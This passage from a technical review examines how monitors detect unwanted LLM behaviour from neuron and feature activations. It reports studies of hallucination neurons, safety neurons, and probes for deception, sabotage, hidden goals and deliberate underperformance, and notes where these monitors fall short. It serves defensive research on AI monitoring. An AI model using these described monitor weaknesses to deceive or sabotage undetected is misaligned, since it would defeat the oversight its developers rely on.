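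The worst case changes once a signature can include every neuron in a group. If all 64 neurons in a group with a correlation of 0.5 shift by μ, the evidence is 64μ²/32.5, or about 2μ², which is as much as two independent neurons would give. The monitor can then do little better than average each group and search the 64 averages for the one that has moved.

Correlation between neurons makes an unwanted behaviour easier to detect if the behaviour shifts a few neurons from each of several groups, but harder if it switches on a whole set of neurons that are normally active together. In the second case, the signature may look like an ordinary change of topic.

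### Estimating the correlations

The theorems assume that the correlations are known, but a monitor has to estimate them from clean inputs. With 1,000 reference inputs and 4,096 neurons, the estimated correlation matrix is singular, so it has no inverse. At least 3,097 independent combinations of neurons don't vary at all in the reference set. Any new input will differ from the reference inputs along some of these combinations, and a test that treated the estimates as exact would count even a tiny difference as infinitely strong evidence.

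Having slightly more inputs than neurons doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the neurons are independent and the monitor has 5,000 reference inputs. Predicting one neuron from the other 4,095 will appear to explain about 82% of its variance by chance. On new inputs, the prediction adds noise, raising the standard deviation of the error from 1 to about 2.4. A shift of 3 then looks like a shift of 1.3. Calibrating the threshold on separate clean inputs would keep the false alarm rate correct but wouldn't restore the lost sensitivity. With 41,000 inputs, ten times the number of neurons, the standard deviation is only 1.05.

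Hall and Jin give a rough requirement for noise recorded as a time series. The effect of estimating the correlations becomes negligible if the record's length grows somewhat faster than n times k. For ten shifted neurons among 4,096, that product is about 41,000, and for forty it is about 164,000. These figures are only a guide, because the result describes what happens as n grows and relies on the regular structure of a time series.

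Regularisation is the usual solution when there are fewer inputs. In its simplest form, it shrinks every estimated correlation towards zero by a fixed fraction, which makes the matrix invertible and limits the weight the test gives to combinations of neurons that hardly varied in the reference set. A strong correlation still helps detection after shrinking. If the monitor shrinks the 0.9 in the two-neuron example to 0.72, a shift in one neuron still becomes 2.1 times as visible, compared with 2.3 times for the correct value.

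A designer could also avoid estimating the full matrix. *Global Testing of Gaussian Means by Combining Marginal and Conditional Evidence* (2026) describes a procedure by Frostig and Benjamini that draws random subsets of the coordinates (here, neurons), applies a test that uses correlations within each subset, and combines the p-values. Each subset's matrix is small and easy to estimate, but if a neuron is predictable only from a handful of others, a random subset containing that neuron will usually leave out the others.

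### Removing a few common factors

If a few shared factors cause most of the correlation between neurons, a monitor can estimate those factors and ignore the rest of the correlation matrix. Bai and Jeng (2025), in *Enhancing Signal Proportion Estimation Through Leveraging Arbitrary Covariance Structures*, use this approach to estimate what fraction of a set of scores has shifted. Raising an alarm is a different task, but the same adjustment would work for it.

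1. Find the directions in which the scores vary most on normal data, and keep the first few as factors.
2. For each new input, estimate the level of every factor by fitting it to all the scores at once. The fit minimises the sum of absolute errors, so a few shifted scores have little influence on it.
3. Subtract the factors' contribution from each score and divide by the standard deviation of what remains.

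If the factors account for half of a neuron's variance, the third step makes a shift in that neuron 1.4 times as large. Removing more factors amplifies the shifts further, but also amplifies the errors in the estimated factor levels. Bai and Jeng regard choosing the best number of factors as an open problem.

They calculated how large a shift their estimator needs in theory, with and without the adjustment. The table shows four of their six cases, with 2% of the scores shifted.

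| Source of the correlations | Scores | Factors removed | Shift needed without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity in 71 samples | 4,088 | 28 | 2.80 | 2.12 |
| Genetic variants in 90 people | 8,657 | 86 | 2.80 | 1.01 |
| One common factor | 2,000 | 1 | 2.80 | 1.29 |
| Correlation fading with distance | 2,000 | 75 | 1.12 | 1.93 |

The adjustment helps a great deal when one factor dominates, but it makes detection worse when the correlation is weak and local. This comparison requires only the correlation matrix and a guess at the fraction of shifted scores, so a designer can run it before choosing a method.

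The two cases based on real data probably look better than they should, because Bai and Jeng treat the correlations measured in those samples as the true ones. In the gene example, a sample of 90 people can yield at most 89 factors, so removing 86 leaves almost no variation in the sample, and the adjustment multiplies one score by 214. Those factors would predict much less for people outside the sample. The same problem could arise when monitoring a layer of 4,096 neurons with a small reference set. Bai and Jeng list the effect of estimation error as future work.

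Ignoring a strong factor shared by all the scores can cause more errors than selecting none of them. *Asymptotic Bayes Optimality of Sparse Multiple Testing Procedures under One-Factor Dependence* (Ghosh and Chakrabarti, 2026) studies how well a method can identify shifted scores when there is a single such factor. In one simulation, 1% of 200 scores had shifted and every pair had a correlation of 0.7. The Benjamini–Hochberg method misclassified 2.7% of the unadjusted scores, while selecting nothing would have misclassified only 1%. Subtracting the estimated factor first reduced the method's error to 0.54%, close to the 0.48% of the best possible rule.

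When the correlations are known and the signals are suitably strong, the best possible rule provably makes fewer errors under one-factor dependence than under independence. Knowing the factor's exact level would not reduce errors further in the limit, because the rule can estimate it accurately from the many scores that share it.

A shifted score can distort the predictions for its neighbours, just as it leaves echoes in innovated HC. Ghosh and Chakrabarti therefore also consider methods that remove the most extreme score, recompute the predictions from the rest and repeat. In simulations with one common factor, *Bayesian Model Pursuit and Near-Oracle Sparse Signal Discovery Under Dependence* (2026) found that one such method often performed almost identically to the best possible rule. However, it needs the correlations, the fraction of shifted scores and the typical size of a shift as inputs.

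### What factor removal does to a change of topic

Factor removal could also reduce false alarms from ordinary changes of topic. In the earlier example, 100 neurons are high only on code, which makes up 5% of both the reference set and the traffic. If they rise by 3 on code, each is then about 2.4 standard deviations above its overall average. But the other 99 predict each neuron's rise almost perfectly, so subtracting the prediction leaves less than 0.1. If an unwanted behaviour raises ten of the 100 by 3, about 2.7 of each increase remains after the same subtraction, whether or not the request involves code.

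This calculation assumes that all 100 neurons respond equally to code. Real neurons may respond unevenly, and the adjustment would not remove those differences. The adjustment also can't correct for a topic missing from the reference set, because the monitor would not have learned that topic's pattern.

Removing the factor would also remove the signature of an unwanted behaviour that raised all 100 neurons together. Kotekal and Gao's best test deals with the same problem by checking both the average it subtracts and the adjusted scores, and raising an alarm if either looks abnormal. *Global Testing of Gaussian Means by Combining Marginal and Conditional Evidence* also develops tests that combine evidence from the original scores with evidence that takes the correlations into account.

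A monitor could apply BJ to the adjusted scores, test separately whether any factor has an unusual level, and give each test half the allowed false alarm rate. The second test would detect the code neurons all being much more active than they ever are on code. If they rose only to their usual level for code, neither test could distinguish the unwanted behaviour from an ordinary programming question.

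## Are the internal signs of unwanted behaviour really sparse and faint?

Higher criticism and Berk–Jones are most useful when a behaviour shifts a small number of neurons, each by a modest amount. The most direct evidence that real unwanted behaviours do this comes from a study of hallucination by Gao and colleagues. They found that fewer than one in a thousand neurons, which they call H-Neurons, are enough to predict when a model will give a false answer.

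### How the H-Neurons were found

Gao and colleagues started from their trivia questions, half of which the model always answered correctly and half of which it always got wrong. Instead of raw activations, they measured how long each neuron's contribution (its activation z_j times its fixed vector w_j) is compared with the layer's whole output h:

contribution of neuron j = ‖z_j w_j‖ / ‖h‖

They averaged this over the words that give the answer and, separately, over the rest of the response. The classifier had to distinguish the answer words in false answers from everything else, including the answer words in true answers. This makes it less likely to use neurons that respond to any factual claim.

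The classifier is a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. It gives each neuron a weight θ_j and minimises

prediction error + λ Σ |θ_j|

A larger λ sets more weights to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues chose the λ that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's accuracy on trivia with the selected neurons switched off. The H-Neurons are the neurons with positive weights.

The table gives the accuracy of these classifiers on new responses and, in brackets, the accuracy of classifiers trained on the same number of random neurons. Half the responses are hallucinated, so guessing scores 50%.

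| Model | H-Neurons per 1,000 neurons | Trivia | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.35 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.01 | 81.0% (61.1%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 83.6% (65.2%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 70.1% (56.1%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 82.7% (68.4%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

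The classifiers also worked on biomedical questions, with accuracies between 66% and 76%. The clear failure was on questions about invented entities, where the H-Neuron classifier for Llama-3.1-8B did worse than guessing.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3. With larger factors, the models generally became more compliant: they more often accepted false premises, followed misleading context, abandoned correct answers when challenged and obeyed harmful instructions. The effect was weaker in the larger models, and in some cases compliance dropped at intermediate factors. The classifiers also worked on the base models, before instruction tuning, which suggests that the H-Neurons acquire their role during pre-training.

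### Attempts to repeat the result

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar procedure to Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant MedGemma 4B, which have 348,160 feed-forward neurons each. The procedure selected only 2 to 9 neurons, depending on the model and the questions. The classifier still predicted hallucinations, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.61 on open web questions to 0.97 on biomedical ones. AUROC is the chance that the classifier gives a hallucinated response a higher score than a faithful one.

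The choice of neurons was much less reliable. In Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron that the classifier had left out. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the classifier to resampled data, on average 45% to 69% of the neurons selected by either of two fits were selected by both. They also tried an L2 penalty, which penalises squared weights and so tends to keep many neurons. At most a quarter of the neurons selected with the L1 penalty were among the highest-ranked ones under L2. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions.

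Switching off nine H-Neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The difference is small, and if the H-Neurons caused hallucination, switching them off should have made the answers more accurate.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested five models on six kinds of task. Classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on the kind of task they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. Setting the selected neurons to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the tendency to hallucinate is spread redundantly over many neurons.

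Their tasks include spotting vulnerable code and judging the sentiment of financial news, and they count any wrong answer as a hallucination, so the poor transfer may partly reflect different kinds of mistake. Cavus and colleagues compared only sets of factual questions and found better transfer, with an AUROC of 0.868 from trivia to biomedicine.

### Why a sparse classifier does not show that few neurons shifted

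A classifier may need far fewer neurons to predict well than the number that carry the information. Suppose a behaviour shifts 1,000 neurons by one standard deviation each, and every pair of them has a correlation of 0.9. A classifier using just one of these neurons gets 69% of responses right, and the best combination of all 1,000 gets 70%. With an L1 penalty, the other 999 are hardly worth including, so the classifier uses few neurons even though the behaviour shifts all 1,000.

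If two neurons are nearly identical, the L1 penalty is the same for a weight of 1 on either neuron as for a weight of 0.5 on both. Which neuron the classifier keeps can then depend on small random variations in the data. With an L2 penalty, splitting the weight halves the penalty, so both neurons stay in. The disagreement between the two rankings therefore points to groups of interchangeable neurons.

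The method also limits how many neurons it can find. An L1-penalised fit generally keeps no more neurons than it has training examples. Gao and colleagues took two sets of measurements from each of 2,000 responses, which gave 4,000 training examples. For Gemma-3-4B, the classifier could therefore have selected at most about 1.1% of the neurons, even if every neuron had shifted.

The results for random neurons in their table are further evidence that the signature is widespread. Gemma-3-4B has about 35 H-Neurons. If they alone carried information about hallucination, a random set of 35 neurons would include one of them only about 0.35% of the time, and classifiers trained on random neurons should score about 50%. These classifiers scored between 56% and 68% on trivia. Some of the accuracy above 50% may arise because Gao and colleagues divided each neuron's contribution by the length of the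 layer's whole output, so a change in that length alters the measurement for every neuron.

### Where hallucination falls on the detection map

For 35 neurons out of 348,160, the rarity β is 0.72 and the detection boundary is μ = 2.4. Taken at face value, that is a sparse signature of the kind the theory describes. None of the three studies reports how far the neurons shift, so we can't tell whether the signature is also strong enough to detect.

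The classifiers' accuracy puts a rough upper limit on how far any single neuron's scores shift between true and false answers. Gao and colleagues' classifier for Gemma-3-4B could choose from all 348,160 neurons and reached 76.9% accuracy. If a neuron's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for true and false answers, a single neuron shifted by 1.5 standard deviations would match that accuracy, and one shifted by 2.4 would classify 88% of responses correctly. A shift as large as 2.4 is therefore unlikely for any neuron on these questions.

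The table repeats this calculation for other results. The upper limits come from accuracy for Gao and colleagues and from AUROC for Cavus and colleagues.

| Model and questions | Source | Neurons selected | β | Boundary μ | Upper limit on one neuron's shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | Gao and colleagues | 35 | 0.72 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | Cavus and colleagues | 9 | 0.83 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
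| Gemma 3 4B, biomedical | Cavus and colleagues | 8 | 0.84 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Mistral-7B, trivia | Gao and colleagues | about 160 | 0.61 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, trivia | Gao and colleagues | about 240 | 0.61 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The typical shift is probably well below these limits. If the 35 neurons in the first row contributed equally and independently, each would have shifted by 0.25. A monitor would then need to pool about 90 hallucinated answers to reach the boundary.

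The limits are higher for invented entities, where two of the classifiers were about 96% accurate, which allows shifts of about 3.5. But the right response to a question about an invented entity is presumably to decline to answer, so those classifiers may partly be distinguishing answers from refusals, which differ in wording as well as in truthfulness.

If only the selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B have shifted, the signature is below the boundary, and a test that isn't restricted to those neurons is unlikely to find it in a single answer. If many more neurons have shifted, as the correlations and the random neurons suggest, the boundary is lower. But with more than about 590 shifted neurons (the square root of 348,160), the signature is no longer sparse in the theory's sense, and adding up squared scores becomes the better test.

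### Shifts measured across a whole layer

Answering this question would require the size of the shift for every neuron in a layer, and nobody seems to have published these figures for unwanted behaviour. The closest substitute is a study of personality. In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,000 prompts describing a person high in some trait and 1,000 describing a person low in it. They recorded each neuron's activation at the end of the prompt and calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Cohen's d is on the same scale as μ.

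For openness, in one layer of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with 14,336 neurons, the results were:

| Size of Cohen's d | Neurons | Share of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | 8,584 | 59.9% |
| above 0.8 | 5,799 | 40.5% |
| above 1.0 | 4,363 | 30.4% |

For the other four traits, between 21% and 29% of the layer's 14,336 neurons had a Cohen's d above 0.8, and the shares in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were higher. With 1,000 prompts in each group, chance alone would produce values of around 0.04, so nearly all of these shifts are real. They are also dense, because they affect at least 3,000 neurons, and a signal usually counts as sparse only if it affects fewer than the square root of the total, which here is about 120.

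Even so, Zheng and colleagues could change a model's apparent personality by editing about 70 neurons per layer. They kept the 0.5% of neurons with the largest differences and discarded any with a low Cohen's d. Finding a small set of neurons that control a behaviour therefore doesn't rule out a shift across thousands.

A prompted personality is not an unwanted behaviour, and comparing opposite extremes probably exaggerates the distance from normal. More basically, a monitor has to judge one input at a time, and averages can hide what happens on each one. Suppose every deceptive answer shifts 40 of 4,096 neurons by 3, but a different 40 each time. Each neuron's average shift is then only about 0.03, so a table of effect sizes would show almost nothing, even though each answer has a clear sparse signature. It would be better to count the neurons that exceed each cut-off on a single unwanted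 output and compare that count with the count for a closely matched harmless output.

### Safety neurons

Several studies look for "safety neurons", which help a model recognise or refuse harmful requests. The number they find depends heavily on the selection rule. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, select a neuron if either its Cohen's d between harmful and harmless requests is above 1.0 or the rise in its average activation on harmful requests is more than two standard deviations above the typical difference in its layer. If the differences followed a bell curve, the second test would select about 2.3% of the neurons in every layer, however small the differences were. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) starts from the top 3% of neurons in each layer and removes those that also rank highly on ordinary text.

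Interventions on safety neurons have had larger effects than those on H-Neurons. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, switching off safety neurons made attacks succeed far more often, while switching off random neurons made little difference. Liang and colleagues edited only the weights of safety neurons in Qwen2.5-3B, and the number of unsafe responses on a set of 313 English prompts fell from 61 to 14. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) concludes from similar experiments that safety is concentrated in a small subset of critical neurons.

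These experiments are good evidence that the selected neurons matter more than random ones, but they don't show that the other neurons' activations stay the same. For a monitor that reads activations, a neuron that shifts without affecting the output is just as useful as one that causes the behaviour.

"Sparse" also has a looser meaning in this literature than in detection theory, where the limit is about √n of n neurons. That limit is 1.6% of a layer of 4,096 neurons and 0.17% of 348,160 neurons. Cavus and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jianhui Chen and others in which intervening on roughly 5% of neurons restored 90% of a model's safety behaviour. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, 3% is 430 neurons, well over the limit of 120. Many sets of neurons that researchers call sparse would therefore count as dense if all of them shifted together.

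The sets of safety neurons also vary with language. Liang and colleagues found more overlap among widely used languages, such as English, than among less common languages or between the two groups. A signature measured on English prompts may therefore appear in different neurons for requests in Bengali.

### Sparsity depends on the coordinates

The same change in a layer's activations can look sparse or dense depending on how one describes it. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), for example, describes refusal as a single direction in the model's running state. It scores each neuron by how much its output points in that direction and classifies the high-scoring ones as safety neurons. A shift along one direction can therefore come from many neurons.

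Sparse autoencoders describe a layer in terms of features. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) explains that each feature has a vector that gives its direction in the layer's original coordinates. If that vector is spread over thousands of coordinates, a change in the feature makes only a tiny change in each of thousands of neurons.

Suppose a behaviour shifts a layer of 4,096 neurons by 8 standard deviations along a direction that involves all of them equally. Each neuron then moves by 8/√4,096, or 0.125 standard deviations. If the noise is independent, the sum of the neurons' squared scores rises by 64, less than its standard deviation of 91, so a test based on this sum will almost certainly miss the behaviour. Now suppose an autoencoder has 65,536 features with normally distributed noise, and one of them matches the direction exactly. That feature shifts by 8 standard deviations, far above the Bonferroni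 cut-off of 5.1 for a false alarm rate of 1%. The behaviour would have to shift the layer by about 15 standard deviations for the sum of squares to have an even chance of detecting it.

Conversely, if a behaviour shifts one neuron and no feature matches that neuron, the change may be spread over many features.

Sparsity even depends on whether we count the numbers inside a feed-forward layer or the coordinates of its output as neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that explains how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They needed about 100 times fewer units when they used the inner numbers than when they used the outputs. With a better method for ranking units, about 200 inner neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, so this set was as sparse as one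 made of autoencoder features. They suggest the inner neurons are sparser because the model applies its non-linear function to each one separately, which gives those coordinates a special role.

The experiment concerns grammar, and it identifies only the neurons that influence the output, not every neuron whose activation changes. It still gives a good reason to monitor activations inside feed-forward layers if a signature is likely to be sparse.

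*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined how often learned features match single neurons. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate a feed-forward layer using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Across 13 transcoders, features that closely match a single neuron accounted for around half of all feature activity in the later layers. For behaviours that involve those features, describing activity by transcoder features instead of neurons makes little difference.

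Other concepts look sparser in transcoder features than in neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For 76% of them, the best feature for the phrase responded most strongly to that phrase, while the best single neuron almost never did. In the layer they examined, Gemma 3 4B has no neuron specifically for "red". It uses three neurons that also respond to other things, and the transcoder combines them into dedicated features.

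Learned features are also less stable than neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each, changing only the random starting values. Only about 22,000 features closely matched between the two, and about half of those corresponded to single neurons. Whether a behaviour appears as one feature or many could therefore depend on those starting values.

An autoencoder's features also change on harmless inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares a model's features on a prompt and on an altered version of it, and finds that about 10,700 to 31,100 of them change per example. Many of these changes may be tiny, but a monitor still has to find an unwanted change among them.

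### Features tied to misbehaviour

The clearest candidates for a sparse signature come from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples begins to misbehave in unrelated situations. *BLOCK-EM* blocks particular autoencoder features during training to prevent this, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) links it to features that represent personas. If a few features control the behaviour, a monitor that reads those features may detect it more easily than one that reads neurons.

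Evidence on deception is more mixed. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compares a model's features under instructions to be truthful and under instructions to deceive. The differences are concentrated in the early and middle layers, and a few features reverse. *Caught in the Act* (2025), however, finds tens to hundreds of directions related to deception in larger models, so the signature may be spread widely even in the best coordinates.

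Effect sizes for features that distinguish reasoning from other text give a sense of scale, though reasoning is not misbehaviour. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), the 100 features with the largest differences have an average Cohen's d of between 0.68 and 1.04, and most other features differ much less. If exactly 100 features shifted, the detection boundary would be 0.7 for an autoencoder with 16,384 features and 1.4 for one with 65,536. Shifts of this size would therefore be borderline, even before considering that most features are usually zero and don't follow a bell curve.

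Some signatures are strong. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes models trained to give wrong answers. A probe could distinguish their activations from those of honest versions almost perfectly, in most cases from the first few layers onwards. But a probe distinguished two versions trained on data unrelated to honesty just as well. Much of the strong signature may therefore come from the extra training itself, and a model that became dishonest in some other way might not show it. Training may also weaken a signature, so a shift measured in one version of a model may be smaller in the next.

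## How much does it help to know which neurons to watch?

Berk–Jones (BJ) and the other global tests search a whole layer because they assume nothing about which neurons a behaviour shifts. A probe tests for one fixed pattern, fitted to labelled examples. A simple calculation shows how much it helps to know the right pattern.

### Ten known neurons and ten unknown ones

Suppose ten of 4,096 independent neurons have each shifted by one standard deviation. If the builders know which ten, the monitor can add those ten scores and divide by √10, which keeps the standard deviation at 1. The result shifts by 10/√10, or about 3.2. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false alarm rate of 1%, and the monitor detects the signature 80% of the time.

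If nobody knows which ten, the bound that holds for any number of neurons limits every test to about 11%. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the alarm itself gives a tighter limit:

power ≤ α + √(α(1 − α)(E[L²] − 1))

Here α is the false alarm rate and L is the likelihood ratio. For this signature E[L²] − 1 is 0.043, so a test that doesn't know which neurons to watch cannot have power above about 3%. At a false alarm rate of one in a million, such a test cannot exceed 0.02%, while the sum of the right ten neurons still has power of about 6%.

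The next table gives the shift needed for 90% power at a false alarm rate of 1%. The last column is for the Bonferroni test in the first row and BJ in the other two. All the figures are calculations that assume the neurons are independent.

| Neurons shifted | Shift needed if known | Shift needed if unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 1.1 | about 4 |
| 40 | 0.6 | about 2.6 |

Knowledge is worth more when more neurons have shifted, because k known shifts of μ add up to a combined shift of μ√k.

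A partly wrong list is still useful. If the monitor adds up s neurons and only u of them have shifted, the combined shift is

uμ / √s

The power is about 45% when a list of ten neurons includes seven of the ten right ones, and 23% when a list of 40 includes all ten.

### Learning the list from labelled examples

Suppose the builders have m labelled examples, half of them with the behaviour. For each neuron, they can compute a training score by subtracting its average without the behaviour from its average with it, then dividing by the standard error of the difference, 2/√m. This score is ordinary noise for an unaffected neuron and shifts by μ√m/2 on average for an affected one.

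The table shows what this achieves for the ten neurons shifted by 1, assuming the builders keep every neuron whose training score is beyond the best possible cut-off and weight those neurons equally.

| Labelled examples | Shift in the training score | Power at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2 | about 5% |
| 40 | 3.2 | about 25% |
| 100 | 5.0 | about 70% |
| 200 | 7.1 | about 80% |

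Fifty examples with the behaviour and fifty without provide most of the benefit of a perfect list of the neurons to watch, but only if the behaviour shifts the same neurons every time.

### Choosing neurons with higher criticism

In practice the builders don't know the best cut-off. Donoho and Jin choose it with a variant of higher criticism:

1. Convert each training score into a two-sided p-value and sort the p-values.
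2. For each rank i, up to a tenth of the list, compute √n (i/n − p(i)) / √((i/n)(1 − i/n)).
3. Find the rank with the highest value, and keep that many neurons from the top of the list.
4. On a new input, add up the kept neurons' standardised scores, reversing the sign of those that were lower when the behaviour was present.

The formula in step 2 is the 2008 version of HC. It does poorly as a global test, but it suits this task because, for small i/n, it estimates u/√s, which determines the classifier's power. In that range, the formula is close to (i − n·p(i)) / √i, where the numerator estimates how many of the top i neurons have really shifted.

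The best list of neurons to watch can include many unaffected ones. If 60 neurons have shifted by 0.8 and the builders have 40 labelled examples, the best cut-off keeps about 24 shifted neurons and 20 unaffected ones, giving a power of about 70% at a false alarm rate of 1%. If the builders allowed at most 5% of the list to be unaffected neurons, they would keep only three or four neurons, and the power would fall to about 20%.

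A theorem by Donoho and Jin gives the best share of useless neurons among those selected. If the shift in the training score is √(2r log n) and n is large, this share is close to zero when r > β, about (β − r)/(2r) when r is between β/3 and β, and close to 1 when r is lower still but learning is possible. The usual practice of keeping false selections rare is therefore a mistake when the aim is to classify inputs rather than to identify neurons.

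Donoho and Jin also tried the method on gene activity. With 32 training samples from two kinds of lung tumour, it kept 182 of 12,533 genes and classified all 149 test samples correctly. With 38 training samples from two kinds of leukaemia, it kept 54 of 3,571 genes and misclassified one of 34 test samples. Both diseases leave strong traces in gene activity, and Donoho and Jin say they chose these datasets because the data illustrate the method so clearly.

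### When no classifier can learn the pattern

Learning has a boundary of its own, which matters when there are fewer labelled examples than shifted neurons. Below it, the error rate of every trained classifier tends to 1/2 as n grows, so training is no better than guessing. Above it, the error rate of a classifier that uses the HC cut-off tends to zero. In terms of m and k, the boundary for the shift in the training score is

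- √(log(nm/k²)) for k above n^(1/4) m^(3/4)
- √(2 log(n/m)) − √(2 log(k/m)) for smaller k

Setting m = 1 in these formulas gives the detection boundary. For 60 shifted neurons among 4,096, the boundary is a shift of 0.99 in each neuron with ten labelled examples, 0.80 with 20 and 0.68 with 40. With a correct list of the shifted neurons, a monitor would detect 60 shifts of 0.68 in an input more than 99% of the time, but 40 examples are too few to identify those neurons.

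In the earlier example of ten neurons shifted by 1, finding the neurons is still the main difficulty with 20 or 40 labelled examples. With 200, the power is about the same as with a perfect list of the neurons, and is limited by how much evidence one input contains.

### Probes for sabotage

Probes for deception and sabotage improved considerably in 2026, mainly because researchers trained them on more varied data. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a false statement that the model should have recognised as false. An earlier part of the transcript, such as a tool result that contradicts the model's report, usually shows whether a statement is false, so the labels don't depend on guesses about what the model intended.

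They tested the probes on AI agents working in simulated computer environments. In some runs, they instructed the agent to carry out a hidden side task as well as the user's task. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes". After many kinds of misbehaviour, "No" would be a lie about what the agent has just done, so a probe for lies can detect sabotage it was never trained on.

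The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on one set of environments, SHADE-Arena, and 98.0% on another, BashArena. The best monitors that read the agents' actions, but not their reasoning, reached 97.7% and 97.6%. The gap was wider at a strict threshold that flagged 1% of harmless steps. There, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a text monitor built on Kimi K3. Performance was still improving with more training data when the full training set was used.

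The agents were following instructions to misbehave, which may leave a clearer trace than misbehaviour a model develops on its own. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore also tested eight models given extra training to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Because a denial that is false for one model can be true for another, the text alone doesn't show whether a model is lying. The probes' AUROC was between 90% and 99.7% for five of the eight models, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for the last. However, asking the model whether it had been truthful and comparing its probabilities of answering "Yes" and "No" worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probes.

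One of the eight models promotes a fictional cloud provider, but only to customers on its enterprise tier. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers, with 2% false alarms. When the same model denied the goal to users on the free tier, where it behaves normally, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. A probe can only detect a pattern that is active at the time, so a clean result in one setting is weak evidence about another.

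### What a high AUROC can hide

The sum of the ten known neurons also has an AUROC of 98.7%. It detects 80% of cases at a false alarm rate of 1%, but only 6% at one in a million. A probe with the same AUROC may detect more or fewer cases at these false alarm rates, depending on the tails of its scores.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report a much worse result in *AgentDecept*. They collected transcripts of agents doing everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under pressure to misreport the result. They ran the transcripts through a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on its activations. The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 1% of honest turns, it caught 18.9% of the deceptive transcripts. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them.

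Only 37 transcripts were deceptive, so 18.9% is seven of them. The probe also read the activations of a model processing the transcript, not those of the agent that wrote it. And the false alarm rate is per turn, while the detection rate is per transcript. An agent's run averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms on different turns were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs. The per-step rates of Hollinsworth and colleagues have the same problem. At 1% per step, an honest task of 100 steps would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, again assuming independence.

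### Do probes carry over to other kinds of deception?

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue that no single probe is enough. They trained 2,000 probes on simple factual statements given to Gemma 2 9B with instructions either to be honest or to deceive. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and the choice of facts for 2.5%.

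Natarajan and colleagues tested probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses. A probe with standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best general-purpose probe raised this by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each dataset from those aimed at particular kinds of deception raised it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain is somewhat overstated because they chose those probes after seeing the results. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Probes trained directly on part of each dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

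In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), Yoo and Skapars studied why probes lose accuracy in new settings. They trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other kinds of deception.

| Test setting | Trained on role-play | Trained on the test setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on insider trading | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Confirming or denying insider trading | 0.874 | 0.950 |
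| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The role-play data did contain the information needed. When Yoo and Skapars restricted the probe to between 8 and 15 principal components (the main directions in which the activations vary), it nearly matched the right-hand column, although its weights still came only from role-play. They needed labelled examples from the new setting to choose those components. To choose components without labelled examples, they asked a language model to judge which ones looked general. This recovered 78% of the possible gain in the first setting and 25% in the third.

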